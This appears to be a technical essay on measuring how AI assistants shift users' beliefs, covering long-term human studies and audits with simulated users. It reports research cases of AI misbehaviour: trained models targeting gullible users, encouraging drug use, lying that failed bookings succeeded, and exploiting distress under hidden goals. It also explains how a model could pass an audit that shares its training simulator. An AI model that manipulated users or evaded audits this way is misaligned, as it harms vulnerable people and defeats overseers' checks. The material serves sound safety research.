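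Training could change both parts of this product. An assistant rewarded when users pick meal plan A might learn to argue for it more persuasively, or it might learn to bring up dinner whenever someone mentions being tired. Here are three invented assistants:

| Training | Share of users exposed | Shift among those exposed | Average shift in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30% | 6 | 1.8 |
| Path-specific, first version | 10% | 5 | 0.5 |
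| Path-specific, second version | 60% | 4 | 2.4 |

If a study paid everyone to discuss the meal plans, the second path-specific version would look the safest of the three, with a shift of 4 points, but in ordinary use it produces the largest shift. Such a version could arise if users like talking about meals and would rate those conversations highly even if their preferences hadn't changed. The path-specific objective allows the assistant to earn that reward.

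The low exposure in the basic-income experiment may not carry over to a trained assistant, because that chatbot had one narrow subject and was instructed to hold back. Training could teach an assistant to influence users in any conversation where doing so raises its reward. If the reward comes from users' ratings, almost every conversation is an opportunity to make the user trust the assistant more.

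Developers can make a first estimate of exposure without recruiting anyone. They send the same real opening messages to both assistants and count how often each raises the subject. Velez and colleagues used this method to balance their chatbot's instructions. On 100 new messages, the chatbot raised basic income in 30% of conversations when arguing for it and 23% when arguing against it. In the first week of real use, 29% of people assigned to hear arguments in favour had encountered the subject, compared with 16% of those assigned to hear arguments against. The later figures count people rather than conversations, but the researchers concluded that the short tests had understated the imbalance. Developers should check the estimate against logs of actual use.

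Multiplying exposure from logs by the shift from a paid conversation is risky, because a passing remark and a conversation devoted to the subject are different treatments. For basic income, this would give 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18 standard deviations, more than five times the effect that eight weeks of use produced. The paid study should at least copy the length and style of the remarks in the logs.

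### What changes with repeated use

Basic income came up too rarely to show what happens when an assistant discusses the same part of someone's life day after day. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) analysed 992 people who talked with a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five consecutive days. One group's model received no information about them, another's received summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third's received a profile based on a long survey. In all three groups, people felt closer to the model over the five days and rated it as more competent and useful. Personalisation did not detectably change how quickly this happened.

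On the first day, people whose model had the survey profile were 0.39 points less willing to take its advice than people with the unpersonalised model. The gap then narrowed by about 0.05 points a day, to roughly 0.19 by the fifth day. This narrowing was barely statistically significant and came from an exploratory analysis, but it shows how measuring only the first conversation can lead researchers to underestimate the influence an assistant will have once people are used to it.

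Akbulut and colleagues also found that people became less comfortable asking other people for advice, except in the group with the survey profile. Random assignment supports the comparison between types of personalisation, but because everyone used an AI, it can't show that using one caused the changes common to all the groups. Thinking about difficult relationships for five days, or answering the same questions every evening, might have had similar effects.

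In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) worked with OpenAI to study 981 people who were told to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. Daily conversations shifted people's preferences towards talking to an AI and away from talking to humans, but only when the conversations turned personal. The passage of time can't easily explain that difference, because the experiment lasted equally long for everyone.

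In two shorter experiments by the same researchers, people discussed an emotional experience for five minutes with either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked with the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked with a person. Shi and colleagues ran the longer study partly because such an immediate answer might reflect only the most recent experience.

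A preference for the assistant over other people matters for anti-manipulation training, because a reward based on ratings or continued use would favour that preference whatever the conversations were about. Measuring the preference properly requires a comparison group that does something equally regular without an AI. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to three weeks of either talking with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. Four weeks after the study ended, the researchers checked how much each group was still using its chatbot or games. Continued unpaid use is a useful outcome in itself, since people may say they don't depend on an assistant but still open it every evening.

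Repeated use can also change what people are able to do alone. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge whether news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake. Sessions took place at the start of the study and after two and four weeks. In each session, participants judged some items alone, discussed them with an AI that argued for the right answer, judged them again, and then judged new items without help.

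Discussion with the AI raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. But accuracy on the new items at the end of the session was 15.3 points lower in week four than in the first session, mostly because people missed more fakes. This assistant would have passed a test that measured only whether beliefs had moved towards the truth.

The evidence that people lost a skill is weaker. If they had, they should also have done worse at the start of later sessions, before using the AI. Their accuracy at that point was 6.8 points lower by week four, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 15.3 points lower to 1.7 points higher. Rani and colleagues suggest that people relied on the AI briefly after using it, or were tired. The study had no group that judged news without an AI for four weeks, and it analysed only 67 of the 105 people recruited. A developer could fix the design by adding such a group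 and testing everyone on new items at the start of each session.

### Choosing when to ask again

To measure whether an effect fades, researchers should switch everyone to the same assistant and keep asking the question, as Velez and colleagues did after their social media pilot. To measure whether it accumulates, they should leave the assistants as they are. Studies of ordinary use can do one after the other. Velez and colleagues had planned a follow-up four weeks after their final survey but cancelled it because the effect was so small, so nobody knows how long the effect of eight weeks of covert argument lasts.

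Most fading seems to happen early, so one follow-up after a week or two and another after a month show more about how a change fades than two late ones. The right date also depends on when people would act on the belief. A week is long enough for a weekly meal plan, while a shift in political views matters if it lasts until the election.

Late follow-ups need many more participants. Suppose an assistant moves people by 2 points and 40% of that remains after a month. Detecting the remaining 0.8 points takes 6.25 times as many people as detecting the original 2, or about 5,500 per group instead of 883. The correlation between a person's first and last answers probably also falls as more time passes between them. If it drops from 0.8 to 0.6, the study needs about 9,800 people per group. A study designed for the immediate effect will often detect no effect a month later, whether or not the shift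 has faded, so the report should give a confidence interval for the decline itself, as Mahjabin and Baten did.

Comparing two training objectives after a month is more realistic. If ordinary training produces a shift of 6 points in the rewarded direction and path-specific training produces a shift of 0.5, the difference is 5.5 points. If 40% of that difference remains after a month, it is 2.2 points, which is about the smallest difference the study could reliably detect with four groups of 500 people and 70% of them returning.

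### Who comes back

The share of participants who return varies widely. About 87% of those in the humility study answered after two weeks. In the basic-income experiment, 81% of each group completed the final survey. Only 52% to 66% answered the surveys that tracked the social media pilot. About 69% of those in the attitude experiments of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* answered again after five to ten months.

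A lasting shift can seem to fade if the people who moved most don't return for the follow-up. Suppose half of an assistant's users move 10 points and the other half move 2, so the average is 6, and neither shift ever fades. If only the second half answers the follow-up, the average there is 2 points, and two-thirds of the effect seems to have gone. Researchers can avoid this error by recalculating the immediate effect for only the people who came back. The ten-month follow-up did this, so it compared the later 1.9 points with 12.9 rather than with the slightly different figure for its full sample.

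That remedy shows how much the shift faded only among people who returned. Researchers still need to check for unequal dropout and calculate bounds for the missing answers, which are far wider when 30% of people are missing than when 2% are. Paying well for the final survey helps reduce dropout. Velez and colleagues paid $10 for the final survey and $2 for each weekly one.

### Weekly questions and changing models

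Asking people about their views every week shows when a shift begins, but may also affect the shift. Someone who has rated basic income every week may notice when a chatbot mentions it, and may feel bound by their earlier ratings. Velez and colleagues placed their weekly question among others about policy and AI and asked it in every group, so the comparison between groups is fair. But the effect may differ from what it would be without the weekly questions.

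The remedies for questions asked during a conversation also work here. A developer could question each person in only one of the middle weeks, chosen at random. With seven middle weeks, each weekly estimate would then use a seventh of the sample, and its standard error would be about 2.6 times as large as if everyone were questioned every week. The developer could instead question only some people in the middle weeks and compare their final answers with everyone else's.

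An assistant can also change during a study that lasts for weeks, because the provider may replace the model, edit its instructions or add a memory feature. The developer should keep the version, instructions and search tools fixed in every group. If a change can't wait, the developer should make it in all groups on the same day and report the results before and after it. Velez and colleagues kept their instruction about basic income fixed and introduced the news story and the suggested topics in all groups at once.

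A change to the assistant makes results over time harder to interpret, even when it is made in every group. Everyone in that experiment entered the eight-week phase on the same day, so they all got the news story at the start of their sixth week and the suggested topics a week later. If the effect had risen then, the cause could have been accumulated exposure, the new features or economic news at the time. Random starting dates would help to separate these explanations. If half of the participants start four weeks later, a jump on the same date in both halves means that something changed in the assistant or the news, while a jump after the same number of weeks of use probably means that the effect is accumulating.

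## Auditing with simulated users

Following thousands of people for weeks is too slow and expensive to repeat for every new version of an assistant. A developer can test each version much sooner on *simulated users*, which are programs, usually language models, that play the user and report the user's beliefs.

Simulation makes very large tests practical. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, sent scripted customer messages to 15 models and collected 619,600 replies. Developers can also use simulation to study people whom it would be indefensible to assign to an assistant that might manipulate them, such as people with delusions. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) built 30 simulated users from 40 published sources on real cases in which people developed or deepened delusions during long conversations with chatbots.

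An auditor can also replay the same simulated user with two assistants. A person who has talked with one assistant can't talk with the other as if the first conversation hadn't happened, so an experiment with people shows only average differences between groups. Replaying shows the difference for each user, including opposite shifts in different users that would cancel out in an average.

By replaying a simulated user's conversation, an auditor can measure the path-specific score, which experiments with people can't measure. The auditor saves the simulated user's beliefs after a run with the default policy, then has a copy of the user with those beliefs rate the candidate answer. The score applies to real users only if they would have reacted as the simulated user did.

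### Running the audit

The auditor first sets each simulated user's starting beliefs. Language models are bad at inventing these. Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, gave 12 models the demographic details and personality scores of 341 real people and asked for each person's opinion of statements about immigration or fuel. No model's answers correlated above 0.31 with the people's own. Copying starting beliefs from people's first answers in an earlier study is safer.

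Some simulated users should come in pairs that differ only in a possible vulnerability. Jiang and colleagues wrote two versions of each customer message, changing only one sentence, for example from "Money is extremely tight for me right now" to "Money is not an issue for me right now." If the assistant treats the two customers differently, that sentence is probably the reason.

During the conversation, the assistant gets its usual system prompt, and the simulated user gets an ordinary task, such as planning a week's meals. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) took a more aggressive approach in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*. A language model played 30 kinds of user, each with a psychological vulnerability such as mania and an aim such as seeking validation. It had instructions to draw out unsafe behaviour, and it ended each conversation when it judged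 it had succeeded, or after ten turns. Across 810 conversations with nine chatbots, the replies became more concerning as the conversations went on. Simulated users without a mental health vulnerability drew significantly less concerning replies. The aggressive approach finds failures quickly, but it can't show how often ordinary users would encounter them.

After each reply, the auditor copies the simulated user and asks the copy to rate the main statement and any side statements. The copy's answers never enter the conversation, so the questions can't affect what the simulated user says next, as they can when people are questioned between turns.

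The auditor then runs the same users with every assistant in the comparison, including the versions with reversed rewards, and with a placebo conversation. Language models' output varies from run to run, so each combination must be repeated several times. In the audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues, the reliability of a score was 0.75 for a single run and 0.90 for the average of three, where 1 would mean that repeated runs always agreed.

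To find out whether training made the assistant target vulnerable users, the auditor can adapt a formula from Jiang and colleagues:

targeting = (shift after training − shift before training, vulnerable users) − (the same difference, matched users)

Suppose the original model moves anxious users 2 points towards meal plan A and calm users 1 point, while the trained assistant moves anxious users 9 points and calm users 3. Targeting is then (9 − 2) − (3 − 1) = 5 points.

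Jiang and colleagues applied their version to how often a reply used the customer's situation as a reason or as pressure. When they told nine open models to promote an option, that rate rose by 6.7 percentage points more for distressed customers than for calm ones, and by 10.4 points more for customers short of money than for those who weren't. But it rose by 3.4 points less for customers who said they understood little about the subject than for knowledgeable ones, so an auditor who tested only one vulnerability could easily have missed the larger increases for the other two groups.

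Finally, the auditor sorts the users by the size of their shift and reads the conversations at both extremes, even if the average shift is small. Leaving all of this reading to a language model would be a mistake. On a test of whether a reply exploited the customer's situation, where chance is 50%, models without special training averaged at most 62% accuracy. Detectors that Jiang and colleagues trained for this task reached 79%.

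### Training that targeted 2% of users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on feedback from simulated users. In each round, the simulated users talked with the current model and gave it positive or negative feedback, which the researchers then used to train the model with the KTO algorithm. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging users to take drugs, agreeing with extreme political views and telling users that failed bookings had succeeded.

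At first, every simulated user rewarded such behaviour. The researchers then made most users in the therapy setting respond sensibly, so that only a minority, whom they called "gameable", gave good feedback when the model encouraged a harmful wish. Their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to identify them and encourage their harmful wishes, while behaving properly with almost everyone else. This happened even when the model was not told that these users were gullible.

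Existing benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the change, and the model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original. Attempts to fix the problem sometimes hid it. Mixing in safety data improved models' benchmark scores but removed little of the harmful behaviour. When another model filtered out bad conversations before training, the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but began persuading users not to book.

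A path-specific objective should prevent only some of this. In the therapy setting, each conversation lasted a single turn and the users already wanted encouragement, so the model earned its reward without changing anyone's mind. Users with the beliefs they would have had under the default would have rated the reply just as highly. The booking assistant, in contrast, earned good feedback by giving users a false belief. In another setting, users were undecided about trying something harmful, such as smoking. The model's advice changed what they did, and the simulation then gave them a good experience, which raised their later ratings. If the developer treats those beliefs and decisions as delicate, the objective removes the reward for influencing them. An audit built only on the therapy setting could therefore fail an assistant whose objective works as designed, although the objective would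 not make users in that setting any safer.

Williams and colleagues had no real users, and they consider the simulated feedback realistic for at least certain minorities of people. El and Zou (2025) partly fill this gap in *Moloch's Bargain*. They trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users, all played by GPT-4o-mini. They then showed real people pairs of product descriptions, one written by a trained model and one by the same model before training. People preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). The simulated customers had preferred it about 55.9% of the time, so the simulation predicted the average human preference very well here.

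The same training increased misrepresentation in that model's sales pitches from 2.3% to 2.6%. In the other model, disinformation in social media posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. El and Zou did not measure whether readers believed what the models wrote. Jiang and colleagues found that targeting doesn't require special training. Twelve of their 15 models used a customer's distress or lack of money to promote an option when the system prompt gave them that goal, while GPT-6.1-sol hardly ever followed the goal.

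### A test of tactics over four turns

*CogManip* is a current test that uses longer conversations. Its 1,000 scenarios cover emotional support, shopping, life planning, civic questions and decisions where the rules are unclear. Each one gives the simulated user a personality, weaknesses and a dilemma, and gives the assistant an objective hidden from the user. GPT-4o played the user in four-turn conversations with 13 models. It also scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulation strategies, such as false urgency and encouraging dependence. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 each averaged more than 30 points out of a possible 150.

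The benchmark also has a resistance index, which runs from 0 if the user gives in completely to 1 if the user stays independent. Resistance was lower where manipulation scores were higher, with a correlation of −0.89 across 65 averages, one for each model in each type of scenario. This correlation may overstate how well the tactics worked, because both measures are scored from the same transcripts, and a judge that detects manipulation may rate the user as less independent for that reason alone.

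*CogManip* did not ask the simulated users what they believed, so its results can't substitute for a measure of belief change. In the real conversations of *The Hidden Puppet Master*, the best of nine automated scores for manipulation or persuasion had a correlation of only 0.14 with how much people's beliefs shifted. A developer could reuse the scenarios, remove the hidden objectives and add private questions about users' beliefs.

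### Whether simulated users change their minds as people do

The most direct comparison between simulated users and people is *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 391 people in the UK about universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. Participants answered on a five-point scale before and after reading three Reddit comments on each topic. Each of six language models then simulated every participant, using that person's demographic details, personality scores and first answer.

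When given people's real first answers, five of the six models showed no clear bias in either direction. Their average error for an individual still ranged from 0.64 to 0.90 of a step on the scale. All six chose neutral positions too often. They also changed their answers more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. When the models had to invent the first answers, they failed to reproduce people's final answers, and the personality and demographic details made no consistent difference.

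An audit that looks for extreme cases has a serious flaw if its simulated users make small, frequent shifts. Suppose 90 out of 100 real people don't move and the other 10 move by two steps. A simulation in which 20 out of 100 users move by one step matches the average shift of 0.2 steps but misses every large shift. Longer simulations may be worse. Pohl and colleagues warn of "simulation drift", in which each round of updating makes the simulated beliefs less realistic and the next round starts from those beliefs.

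Other comparisons also suggest that simulated users are too easily led. In the study by Proma and colleagues, people and models saw other people's opinions and could then revise their own. Eleven of the 12 models followed those opinions more closely than people did. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer in a customer service test. The simulators cooperated too readily, volunteered all their information at once and seldom pushed back when the assistant made a mistake. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 on an index of similarity to human users, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. More capable models did not consistently simulate users more faithfully, so upgrading the model behind a simulated user may not improve the audit.

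Predicting a real person's shift is a slightly different task, and models are only moderately good at it. *The Hidden Puppet Master* gave four models the transcript of each human conversation and the person's first rating, and asked them to predict the second. The correlation between predicted and actual shifts ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. GPT-4o did best, but its typical error was about 20 points, close to the shifts' standard deviation of about 22. On average, GPT-4o predicted shifts 1.3 points too low and Llama-3.1-70B predicted them 2.8 points too high. Average errors of that size could decide whether an assistant passes a test with a 2-point margin.

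Models also differ from people in which arguments they accept. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, took 3,016 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly acknowledge replies that change it. One reply in each pair had changed the poster's view and the other had not. When eight models were asked to play the poster, they were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some rejected too many arguments and others accepted too many. People were more often persuaded by replies that introduced new material, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post.

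*SimulatorArena* (2025) concludes that simulated users can be an effective, low-cost substitute for people in evaluating assistants over several turns. That may well be true for ratings of helpfulness, but it may not extend to an assistant's effect on users' beliefs, which is harder to judge from a transcript.

### A simulated user with explicit beliefs

Moore and colleagues tried to build a better simulator from their turn-by-turn data on people. Each simulated user has a small network that links the statement under discussion to related beliefs. A language model splits each incoming message into claims, and the program raises or lowers the beliefs that each claim bears on. A language model then writes the user's reply from the updated beliefs. The researchers compared this simulator with a plain language model and with one whose prompt described the network.

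GPT-5.4 read 50 conversations of each kind, with the belief ratings, and scored how human they seemed. The other measures in this table are in points on a 100-point belief scale:

| Who played the user | Human-likeness score | Error in predicting a person's beliefs | Gap between arguing for and against | Extra movement from bare repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief network | 81.3 | 14.3 | 7.7 | −6.9 |
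| Plain language model | 64.7 | 14.5 | 15.4 | +7.6 |
| Language model told about the network | 64.2 | 14.5 | 23.6 | +9.8 |
| People | 80.0 | 15.1 | not measured | not measured |

The belief network scored 81 against 80 for people, but a language model did the scoring, so the result shows only that the conversations seemed human to GPT-5.4. The next column compares each simulator's final beliefs with those of real people who had similar starting beliefs, and the three simulators barely differ on this measure. All of them did slightly better than using one person's answer to predict another's, which is not surprising, since a guess near the average is usually closer than the answer of one randomly chosen person. This comparison covered one statement and 76 people, and Moore and colleagues treat it as a pilot.

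The last two columns are more useful to an auditor. On some statements, language models playing the user changed their views much more when a persuader argued for the statement than when it argued against it. In a test that reverses the reward, this asymmetry could produce a shift that appears under both rewards but would not occur in real users.

For the last column, the researchers compared the effects of GPT-5's arguments with those of a program that only repeated that the statement was true or false. The language models changed their ratings more in response to the program. In one conversation about internet censorship, the plain model's rating rose from about 3 to 92 after repetition, but hardly changed when GPT-5 argued the case. Only the belief network changed its ratings less in response to repetition than to arguments.

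As a result, the choice of simulator changed which persuaders looked best. Among six persuaders, the repeating program ranked second with the plain language model, first with the model that knew about the network, and last with the belief network. The choice of simulator could also change a comparison between ordinary and path-specific training. If path-specific training makes an assistant less repetitive, a plain language model might show a large fall in influence that would not occur with real people.

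### When training and audit share a simulator

A path-specific objective usually needs a simulator in training to estimate how the user's mind would have developed under the default. If the audit uses the same simulator for convenience, it will repeat the simulator's errors from training.

Suppose an assistant learns to leave out the drawbacks of plan A. This moves real users 4 points towards the plan, and their changed preference raises their ratings. The training simulator is built on the assumption that people don't react to what an answer omits, so its estimate of users' beliefs and preferences is the same as under the default. The developer therefore doesn't correct the ratings, and the assistant is still rewarded for the omission. When the same simulator plays the users in the audit, their preferences don't shift, so the assistant passes and the audit fails to detect the remaining control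 incentive.

Moore and colleagues warn that optimizing against a simulator that doesn't behave like people can systematically favour the wrong strategies. For example, a persuader trained against their plain language model might learn just to repeat its claim. An assistant trained with a path-specific objective might similarly learn phrasing that leaves one simulator's reported beliefs unchanged, even if the same phrasing would change a person's beliefs.

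The remedy is to audit with simulators and judges that played no part in training. *MIMESIS* (2026) tested assistants with nine user models that were absent from their training. Weilnhammer and colleagues used Anthropic's models both to play the users and to judge the replies, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out safest. When they repeated its audit with OpenAI's GPT-5 in both roles, Sonnet 4.5's score for concerning behaviour rose from 1.02 to 1.90 on a ten-point scale. They point out that this is still below the next best score, 3.02. But that score came from the original audit, and the other chatbots' scores might also have changed with a new auditor.

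### Calibrating simulators against people

An auditor can reduce these errors by checking simulators against people who talked with the same assistants. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, argue that similar results in one setting are not enough to justify replacing people with simulators in another. They cite a comparison with 156 published experiments, in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. Depending on the model, the models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. Simulators with that record are poorly suited to an audit in which the developer hopes to find no effect.

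To calibrate simulated users, the auditor first runs a small randomized study with people. For each participant, the auditor creates a simulated user with the same first answer, assigns it to the same assistant and runs the conversation. The simulated and human groups should match on the average shift, the share of users whose answers don't change, the share with very large shifts, the placebo group's results and the difference in effect between arguing for A and arguing for B.

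The matched sample can then correct the larger simulation. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) uses a method called prediction-powered inference, which estimates the simulator's bias and subtracts it:

corrected effect = effect in the large simulation − (simulated effect − human effect, in the matched sample)

If the large simulation gives an effect of 3.0 points, and the effect in the matched sample is 3.4 points for the simulated users and 2.2 for the people, the corrected effect is 3.0 − (3.4 − 2.2) = 1.8 points. The same paper tests weaker versions of the correction, because the full one can overcorrect when simulated answers predict human ones poorly.

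Using simulated users reduces the number of people a study needs, but not by much. At best, the proportional reduction is about the square of the correlation between simulated and human shifts. If a simulator matched the correlation of 0.46 that GPT-4o achieved when it read real transcripts, the reduction would be about 21%, and a study that needed 883 people per group would need about 700.

The auditor should keep some topics out of the calibration. With human data on ten topics, for example, the auditor could use six to adjust the simulator and four to test it. The auditor should also check the results topic by topic, because Pohl and colleagues found errors that cancelled out when they pooled their topics. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) proposes that researchers use a model's estimates only after they pass an equivalence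 test against human data.

Several simulators are better than one, as long as they work differently. The eight models that simulated Reddit posters agreed with one another much more than with people, so agreement among simulated users built on eight language models is much weaker evidence than it seems. A belief network and a model trained on real users' messages would make a more useful pair. If the two give different results for an assistant, the auditor should report both rather than average them.

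Simulated users are often hardest to calibrate in the cases where they are most attractive. For example, nobody will run the matching study on people with psychosis. Weilnhammer and colleagues asked 27 clinicians to rate how realistic their simulated exchanges were, and the ratings averaged 4.15 out of 5. This shows that the messages read like those of real patients, but not that real patients' beliefs would have changed in the same way as the simulated users' beliefs.

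### What an audit's findings support

The most reliable findings are about the assistant's own behaviour, because they hold even if the simulated users are unrealistic. For example, an audit can show that the assistant told an anxious user that plan A was the only safe choice, but told an otherwise identical calm user that the plans were equally healthy. It can also show that the assistant claimed that a failed booking had succeeded. A developer can act on such findings immediately.

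A shift in a simulated user's beliefs is a reason to test people. If an audit finds that the path-specific assistant moves simulated anxious users 9 points towards plan A, the developer can recruit people who worry a little about their diet, rather than people with eating disorders, and measure whether they shift towards plan A too. The audit makes that study cheaper by identifying the topic, the kind of user and the turn at which the shift began. The study may still find no shift, since simulated users often react when people don't.

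An audit that finds no failures supports a much weaker conclusion. If no user in 10,000 random conversations moves by more than 40 points, the true rate of such shifts among those simulated users is probably below 3 in 10,000. This limit doesn't apply to real people, because it assumes that the simulated users react as real people would and that the auditor included the right kinds of user. Even if it did apply, it would allow up to 300 cases among a million users.

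Simulated users are easily led, but not always by the things that sway people. The plain language model that gave way to bare repetition hardly moved when GPT-5 argued the same case, and the models that played Reddit posters gave emotional appeals less weight than people did. An assistant whose influence depends on warmth or a new argument might therefore move people even if it can't move simulated users. For the same reason, the rule that admits a model's estimates after an equivalence test makes an exception for claims critical to safety, which still need independent evidence from people.
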